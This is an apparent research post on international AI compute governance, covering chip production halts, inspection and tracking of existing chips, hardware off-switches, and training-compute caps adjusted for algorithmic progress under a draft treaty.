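The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that policies for building fabs take about a decade to have an effect, which is too late if AI advances quickly. That is a good objection to plans for adding capacity, but stopping existing production works much faster. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power available at the end of that year had been added in the previous 12 months.

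### How fast production could come back

If a halt on AI chips still allowed phone chips to be made, the fabs and their workforce would remain. They could return to making AI chips much sooner than a new industry could start from nothing. If companies had kept building capacity during the halt, production might resume at a higher rate than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. A rule that stopped AI chip production but allowed two more years of such construction would let companies accumulate the capacity to make chips instead of the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues give this as the reason for their quota, which would discourage companies from building capacity they couldn't use.

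Dismantling would have a much longer effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that without existing chips or the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI, which would give other governments years to notice and intervene. Critics can object that even after the safety problems were solved, the world might have to wait ten years for the hardware to use the solution.

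ASML's history suggests that a decade is plausible. The company shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and commercial production with EUV began 13 years later. China is now trying to build its own EUV tools. A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light but hadn't yet printed a wafer when Reuters investigated it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that China hopes for working chips by 2028 but that 2030 is more realistic.

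Other forecasts give later dates. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as their starting point for commercial EUV production in China, and experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. These dates conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because a laboratory can make a few working chips long before a factory can make millions at a reasonable cost. Only the factory would rebuild a large chip stock.

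A country that had dismantled its own chip industry would probably rebuild it faster than China can build one for the first time, since its engineers would know what works. But Krueger believes that no individual at TSMC knows how to make advanced chips and that only the company as a team can do it. If so, much of that knowledge would be lost when the team broke up, and the blueprints alone wouldn't be enough to recover it.

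### Hidden chips would count for more

A production halt would also keep a covert project's share of the world's chips from shrinking. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of all those sold by the end of 2025. If the chip stock then grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, the cluster's share would fall to about 0.03%. Under a halt it would stay at 0.5%. If governments also retired chips they knew about, the share would rise, and the hidden chips would become more valuable to whoever had them.

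Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under their assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, 100,000 H100s could match the largest known training run in about two months, whether the rest of the world had 20 million chips or 350 million. This argument is convincing if the worry is that a covert project might build an AI nobody can control, but less so if the worry is that the project might gain a military or economic lead, because a larger lawful stock of chips would help other countries keep up or defend themselves.

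Halting chip production would at least make it hard for a covert project to grow. Its owners couldn't divert newly made chips, and they would struggle to replace failed ones. They would have to rely on chips made before the halt, which a production ban wouldn't remove.

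## What should happen to the AI chips that already exist?

Epoch AI counted 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock of chips has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it is now close to 50 million.

Most of these chips are in the United States and belong to a few companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of the best-known developers rent most of their chips. OpenAI had access to an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

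A government that wanted to control most of the stock could therefore start with five American companies. Chips that nobody has counted would be harder to control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed plan for existing chips is in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. Its members would form a coalition under an Executive Council. The council would at first include only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would coordinate inspections, keep the registers of chips and propose changes to the limits, and either country could also veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit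 immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Members of the coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that brings superintelligence closer. They would monitor existing AI chips, track new ones, and refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition. If a country or company broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the project.

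Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips count together toward the limit if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. The researchers calculate that 16 H100s would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They also chose the number because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

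Owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is once inspectors had installed their equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Each country would submit a register with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, and update it every 90 days. The country would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that an owner could not report a chip as broken and repair it later.

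### Finding the chips

The search described in an appendix to the draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could complete a banned training run the fastest.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When monitoring should begin | Useful methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10,000 | About a day or less | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
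| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 to 1,000 | 12 days to 4 months | Day 100 | Owners' reports, interviews, inspections, payments for handing over chips |
| 16 to 100 | 4 months to 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments, undercover operations, monitoring of the black market |

The search depends on preparation, so governments should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 when the treaty takes effect. On the first day, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next ten days, officials would go through server sellers' records and interview people who build and maintain data centres.

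Inspectors would also visit places that use unusually large amounts of electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts, so inspectors would check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre.

The first steps are credible because outsiders can already do part of the work. Epoch AI, which has no power to inspect anything, used satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence in *Huawei Horinger* to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty text is more optimistic than these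 estimates in the appendix, since it gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above 16.

Most chips are in large data centres, so inspectors could monitor most of them long before they found every cluster. To find the rest, inspectors could track the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because few companies make AI chips and because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

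AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips in declared projects to work out how many are unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues expect this to work even for secret government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

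However, the count would have to be very accurate. A 1% error in a count of 20 million chips would be 200,000 chips, which in about a month could do as much computation as the largest known training run. Governments are unlikely to be able to tell from sales records alone whether a rival has a hidden cluster of that size, so they would still need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### Checking what the chips are doing

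Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from inference. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that run a finished model mostly receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and slow the group's connections to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

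Reinforcement learning makes this method less useful. A model attempts many tasks and developers train it using its scores, so much of the computation is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective for this reason. Slow connections would still seriously hinder the older kind of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

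Another approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator of a data centre lists every job it has run, and inspectors rerun a sample to check that the list is accurate. They then work out whether the unexplained hours add up to enough for a banned training run. To protect company secrets, the reruns would have to take place on computers that both countries trust, and nobody has built a data centre like that yet.

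AI Frontiers argues that people can do this without new technology. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already keep such records, and inspectors could also ask employees what a particular computing job is for. The essay compares this to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand at each other's bases. Warheads are easier to judge, though, because an inspector who finds a large computing job has to understand the research well enough to know whether the company's explanation is true.

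The draft treaty requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't be confident about what the chips are doing. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. This rule might affect many data centres at first.

The basic tools for overseeing existing chips are available. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. They expected that gathering chips in declared facilities or developing inference-only hardware would take significant effort, and thought controls inside the chips were further off. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how researchers have since begun to develop and pilot tools, including ways to prove that chips are running only inference. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with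 China to prepare verification measures.

### Off-switches inside the chips

An off-switch would let governments stop chips they can't find. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security circuits into every AI chip. Each circuit would control a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or passing data along, and block it without a valid licence.

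When the chip starts, each circuit has an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the hardware. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left. A stolen or hidden chip would therefore stop working once its owner could no longer get licences.

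The number of circuits is the main protection against tampering, because someone would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. The design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats withstanding a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious test, but that case matters most for a treaty between the United States and China.

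Several countries could share the authority to license chips, so that a chip would run only if all of them approved. But each country could then shut down the others' AI services by withholding approval, which governments might find hard to accept. The licences would also control only whether a chip runs, and Petrie leaves licences for particular kinds of work to future research.

Off-switch circuits can't be added to finished chips, and a new design takes years to reach the market. If chip production halted, no chips with these circuits would join the existing stock. If production continued and the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, with an off-switch in every new chip, chips without one would fall to about 15% of the total in two years. Governments that want both a production halt and off-switches would have to add controls to old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI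 Development* estimates that engineers could design and test a secure processor to sit beside an existing chip in less than two years. Scher and colleagues hope that fitting new controls to old chips would take one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Petrie's earlier proposal, an off-switch in the software that controls a chip's hardware, would be faster to add but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat.

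### Four possible fates

Governments could let the chips keep running existing models under supervision, store them, let them wear out, or destroy them. The table uses the earlier three-year example, in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The chip stock stops growing on the first day, and chips last five years.

| Fate of the chips | H after three years | Overhang | Time until the chips could train again | Existing AI services |
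| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored inference, with replacements for worn-out chips | 1 | 27 | Days to weeks | Continue |
| Sealed storage | 1 | 27 | Days to months | Stop |
| Retirement without replacement | 0.86 | 23 | Days to weeks for the remaining chips | Shrink, slowly at first |
| Destruction of 90% of the stock | 0.1 | 2.7 | Over a year to replace the lost chips | Mostly end |

Estimates of how soon chips could return to training are rough. Chips that are already running could start training almost as soon as the rules allowed it, or after some weeks if inspectors had replaced their fast connections. Chips in a warehouse would take longer, since new chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery, according to Epoch AI.

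Monitored inference is the cheapest option for society. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chips freed from research and training, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, could help meet this demand. But monitored inference also keeps nearly all the compute overhang, because every chip stays installed, powered and ready to resume training.

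The models running on those chips could also help develop better AI. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model. In 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. That is harder to assume now. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have called for the ability to pace automated AI research. Inspectors would probably have to monitor how developers use their own models. AI Frontiers suggests limiting the compute used for automated AI research and the time that AI agents may work on their own.

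**Sealed storage** leaves the same overhang, because the chips still exist. But it is much easier to verify, since an inspector only has to confirm that a chip is off and hasn't moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. Storing chips away from data centres would also give other countries some warning before the chips could be used for training again. Chips in storage may outlast chips in constant use, so after a long pause the overhang could be larger than if they had kept working. Storage still makes sense for chips that inspectors can't monitor properly.

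**Retirement without replacement** does little to shrink the stock of chips in a short pause because most of them are new. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly five years, 86% would remain after three years, 62% after four and none after five. Real chips would fail more gradually, and owners would try hard to keep them running. Retirement could still reduce the overhang substantially in a pause of five years or more, without forcing anyone to give up a working chip.

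**Destruction** is the only one of the four that could greatly reduce the overhang within a three-year pause. Governments would have to destroy 26 of every 27 chips to cancel out three years of better algorithms, which would leave about 740,000 from a stock of 20 million. Those chips could together match the largest known training run in about eight days, so governments would still have to monitor them.

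Chipmakers could also replace any chips that governments destroyed. At the 2025 rate of about 13 million new H100-equivalents a year, replacing 18 million would take about 16 months. Destroying chips would therefore have a lasting effect only if chip production stays shut down.

Countries have given up valuable equipment before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But AI chips, unlike warships, serve customers, and OpenAI alone has about a billion. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips for the same reasons they would allow new ones, though they acknowledge that this would leave other countries less time to react if one country broke the agreement.

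### Objections from owners and governments

AI companies would resist letting a rival country's inspectors read their code. AI Frontiers argues that governments can already steal these companies' secrets easily, because employees change jobs, publish research and share breakthroughs on company messaging systems. That may persuade governments, but a company could still lose a lot if its competitors learned all its secrets at once. Monitoring only the chips would reveal less, and storing them under seal would reveal almost nothing. The draft treaty also allows more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites.

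In a LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that inspectors would never see classified government sites, and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The reply was that other countries could punish a country that refused inspections and slow its secret projects by force or economic pressure. Sales records would help show how many chips a government was hiding, but not what it was doing with them. A refusal could therefore leave rivals unsure what the country was doing, and they might leave the agreement.

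Owners might call the plan a seizure of their property. Monitored inference takes the least from them, because they keep their chips and can earn money from them. Storage and destruction would require compensation. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays the owners. Twenty million H100s would cost about $625 billion at the 2025 price, although newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Governments could also offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips voluntarily, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them.

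People could try to evade the 16-chip limit by keeping many clusters just below it. Scher and colleagues reply that the rule also covers separate clusters that work together, and that countries would monitor chip sales for signs of new clusters. Hiding 100,000 H100s this way would take at least 6,250 locations, and a project that size would be hard to keep secret. Smaller projects would be easier to hide. The technical body could lower the limit to 8 chips if 16 proved too high.

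Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these measures, but they consider it more dangerous to let a few people control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. The 16-chip limit is meant to exempt ordinary computer owners.

That protection would not last if algorithms kept improving. If they improved 3-fold each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years to prevent the same capabilities. A single H100 would then exceed the limit, and some years later ordinary home computers would too.

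## Should a training cap fall as algorithms improve?

Better algorithms would undermine a training cap in the same way as the limit on chips. The cap counts the operations in a training run and ignores how well a developer uses them. With C as the cap in FLOP and A as the efficiency of algorithms,

permitted capability = C × A

so a fixed cap lets capability rise as fast as algorithms improve.

### The limits in the draft treaty

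Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the largest known run. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would see the training code and data, and officials from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before it.

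Several well-known models are just above the ban's compute threshold. V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its successor R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because many are free to download and nobody could recall them.

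Scher and colleagues chose a low cap, 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows what size of training run is dangerous and because a low cap leaves a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a run at the cap would not match the largest known run until about 5.7 years after that run took place. At 10-fold a year, it would take 2.7 years. Until then, older and larger models would still be better than anything developers could legally train from scratch. A cap set at the size of today's largest run would have no buffer, so the first model trained at that size with better methods would advance the frontier.

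Any lasting change to the cap would need the approval of both the United States and China. If they disagreed, the cap would stay the same and allow more capable models each year as algorithms improved. A treaty could instead schedule reductions that take effect unless both countries agree to stop them.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

To hold permitted capability constant, the cap has to shrink by the same factor as algorithms improve. If they become g times as efficient each year,

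cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ g^t

If the cap falls 3-fold a year, it drops from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years and reaches 10^22 after about 4.2 years. By then the ban would cover the whole range in which runs need permission, unless the lower threshold had fallen too. To keep covering the same kinds of model, that threshold would have to drop from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in three years.

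The table shows how long such runs take, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips do 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | On 16 H100s | On one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 14 months |
| 10^22 | 7 days | 4 months |
| 3.7 × 10^20 | 6.5 hours | 4 days |

If the cap fell 3-fold a year, an owner who stayed within the treaty's 16-chip limit would need two years to reach the initial cap, but after three years of reductions the same chips could reach the cap in under a month. After 4.2 years, a single chip could reach it in four months, and governments would have to track every chip. A falling cap would therefore be practical to enforce against small hidden clusters for perhaps three or four years, and for much longer in large data centres with inspectors on site.

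Leaving the cap at 10^24 FLOP would not avoid this problem. A covert project can use the newest algorithms anyway, so the minimum compute needed for a dangerous training run would still fall.

The lower threshold would also start to affect people who don't intend to build anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If it fell to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, someone with a single H100 could cross it in less than a week.

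### What a falling cap stores up

A falling cap keeps capability from gradually rising, but it adds to the overhang. The next table uses the earlier example, in which algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the chip stock either doubles yearly or is frozen. The middle row shows a compromise in which the cap falls at half the rate needed to hold capability steady, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Permitted capability | Overhang if chips double yearly | Overhang if chips are frozen |
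| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cap | 10^24 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Cap falls 1.7-fold a year | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.2 | 42 | 5.2 |
| Cap falls 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 | 216 | 27 |

If chips double yearly, permitted capability times overhang is 216 in every row of the table, so lowering the cap only moves potential from what developers may build now to what they could build if the cap disappeared. The table also leaves out the gap that would exist from the first day of a 10^24 FLOP cap, since the largest known run used 500 times that much compute.

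The better choice depends on how the cap is likely to end. Under a fixed cap, capabilities will almost certainly creep up, but gradually and visibly. A falling cap creates a larger gap, which does harm only if the cap fails suddenly or someone evades it. A falling cap therefore suits a treaty that its members expect to keep until they have solved the safety problems, and then lift gradually. A fixed cap is better for a national law that a court might strike down within two years, because it would leave less capability to be released at once.

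Freezing the chip stock makes a falling cap much safer, as the last column shows, but only limits on research could reduce the remaining gap.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Writing a good schedule for a falling cap requires knowing g, the rate of algorithmic progress, but estimates of it vary widely. Epoch AI's review describes two main methods. One is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute the most efficient models need to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. The best-known study, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, combined the two and estimated 3-fold progress a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. A 2025 study with the same lead author estimated 6-fold a year with its main approach and 20-fold with an alternative.

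Company insiders give similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessing that algorithmic efficiency grows about 4-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every six months, compared with about every eight months at 3-fold a year.

Epoch AI uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show why a trend line through a handful of models proves little. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for a year, it would rise by an absurd 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

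MIRI's high estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year has a milder form of this problem. A reader of MIRI's post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with relatively little compute. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the most efficient methods improve. But a cap far below the frontier is partly meant to stop small developers from matching large models, and for that purpose the right measure is how fast they can catch up.

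The lowest recent estimate of efficiency growth is 1.57-fold a year, measured at a budget of 10^19 FLOP in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained models on combinations of model designs and datasets, using one published design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The experiment leaves out machine-written data and reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress of the last two years, so 1.57 is probably too low for AI as a whole.

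The rate of algorithmic progress may not be steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. A cap that falls smoothly would be far too high after a discovery like that.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated this with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. This happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress contributed more uncertainty to the outcome than all the other inputs combined. If progress did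 accelerate this way, any schedule for lowering the cap based on past rates would soon be useless.

### Why the size of the run matters

Most estimates of g come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. Under a cap, training runs can't grow, so algorithms that help mainly at large scale would contribute less to g. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. It does little for small models but has become important in large ones. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, helps models of every size.

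Efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, applies this finding to the draft treaty. It reports that the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold had runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, and even that slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than the treaty's figure of 3-fold a year suggests, and that the case for banning research is therefore weaker.

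An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to an extreme. With A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute, it sets

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which further gains require a larger training run. Suppose A and T both start at 1, and after three years A is 27 while the available chips would allow a T of 8. A fixed cap holds T at 1, so permitted capability also stays at 1. If the cap then ends, T rises to 8 and algorithms can contribute a factor of 8 as well, so capability jumps to 64. In the ordinary model, the same cap allows capability to rise 27-fold and leaves an 8-fold gap. Scale-dependent algorithms therefore make a fixed cap behave more like a falling one, with less growth under the cap and a larger jump when it ends.

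Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the effect is so large. He accepts that growing training runs inflate measured progress, but guesses that AI companies compare their new methods with recent ones, over periods when compute grows little. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. The fairer test is to run the new methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the result matches what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

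Davidson's calculation is about an intelligence explosion, but it also applies to a cap, which likewise holds training compute constant. A correction that looks small for one year grows over a long cap. In his example, it reduces the increase in permitted capability from three years of progress from about 37-fold to about 16-fold, which is still large.

There are other reasons to expect creep under the treaty's cap. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the runs in Forethought's comparison, so many scale-dependent methods would already work at scales far below it. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from it at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Patel and Han suggest that better data might help most in small runs, because a small model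 has less room for junk. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found so many methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep making their runs larger. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit 10^24 FLOP.

The right value of g is therefore the yearly gain at the size of the cap, and nobody has published a measurement of this gain. The next table shows how much depends on g.

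| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 10.2 |
| Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^21 | 2.0 |
| MIRI's highest figure | 60 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

If the schedule assumed that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the true rate was 10-fold, permitted capability, measured in effective compute, would rise 37-fold in three years. If the schedule assumed 10-fold and the true rate was 3-fold, new models would end up with 37 times less effective compute than intended, and developers would have good grounds to complain. The two lowest estimates come from runs far smaller than the cap, so they are probably too low for runs of 10^24 FLOP. If the true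 rate is near 10-fold a year, regulators could enforce a falling cap against small clusters for only about two years.

### What a cap on training misses

Even a perfectly adjusted cap would not keep AI capability constant, because a model's abilities depend on more than the size of its original training run.

Post-training is further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's review, it improved early reasoning models about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would have. The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to cover post-training of existing models. But the low cap gives no buffer here, because developers start from the best models in the world, so any better method immediately advances the frontier. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could also perform the full 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

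Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, lets capped runs catch up with older models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. If modern models could be distilled with the same share of compute, which is far from certain, a run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can do. The usual way of counting FLOP ignores the computation that went into the larger model. Distillation alone doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one, so it spreads capability more than it advances it.

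Developers can also get more from a finished model by running it for longer. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, two independent attempts give a 75% chance of at least one success, and a reliable checker can pick out the right answer. A training cap leaves chips free for these longer runs. In the three-year example, developers would have eight times as many chips to run their models on.

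Capability can also improve through the software around a model, such as programs that let it use a computer, check its own work or divide a job among several copies. Much of this software is ordinary code and written instructions, which need no training. The draft treaty's definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Many of these improvements would also work with larger models once the cap ended, so they raise capability during the cap without closing the gap with those larger models.

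### Caps set by measured capability

An alternative is to limit what models can do. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which limited the size of the explosion regardless of the bomb's design. Scher and colleagues would prefer a similar limit for AI, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the model after training is too late if creating it is itself dangerous.

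Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. They would keep the cap in FLOP, but have regulators lower it when a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less computation than the previous best. If a result that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^23, the cap could fall to that level. They want regulators to be able to act quickly, as under the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's FLOP thresholds without full approval from Parliament.

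This would replace a guess about future progress with a measurement of past progress, but the result depends on what regulators compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with standard transformers. Regulators would do better to fix the reference method and the size of the training run in advance, then apply Davidson's fairer test at the size of the cap.

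The draft treaty would give inspectors most of what they need. They would see the code and data for every approved run above 10^22 FLOP and could ask for copies of the model during and after training. They could also halt a run that showed worrying abilities, which would in effect limit the capability of models trained in runs of that size.

Developers could still distort measurements of algorithmic progress. Models trained to do well on the tests would make progress look faster than it is, and the cap would fall too far. Developers who wanted a higher cap could keep their best methods out of approved runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, which in practice means setting the cap lower than the measurements suggest.

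The treaty also includes a way to stop creep without lowering the cap: it would restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. If the list never changed, A and permitted capability would stay constant for those runs. The overhang would still grow as much as under a falling cap, because better methods would exist and anyone could use them once the treaty ended. Covert projects could use them immediately.

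For a treaty that starts as low as 10^24 FLOP, the list and occasional reductions based on measurements seem more sensible than a fixed schedule. The buffer gives regulators a few years to find out how fast capped training improves. With a cap close to today's frontier, they would have to choose a rate of reduction immediately, while the estimates still range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold a year.

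## Can research that makes AI training cheaper be restricted?

Lowering a training cap doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods, so governments would have to slow the research itself to reduce the algorithmic part of the gap. If restrictions halved algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, in the three-year example, the overhang with chips frozen would be about 5 instead of 27.

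Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the least intrusive approach would be to limit how much computing power they can use. Such limits would have to be very tight to have much effect.

### How much compute an innovation needs

Barnett's 2025 study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 covered 36 innovations. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

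The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in less than a day. Of the innovations on the list, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once took the most compute to develop, at 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

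The table counts the innovations that would have fitted within various limits. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of them.
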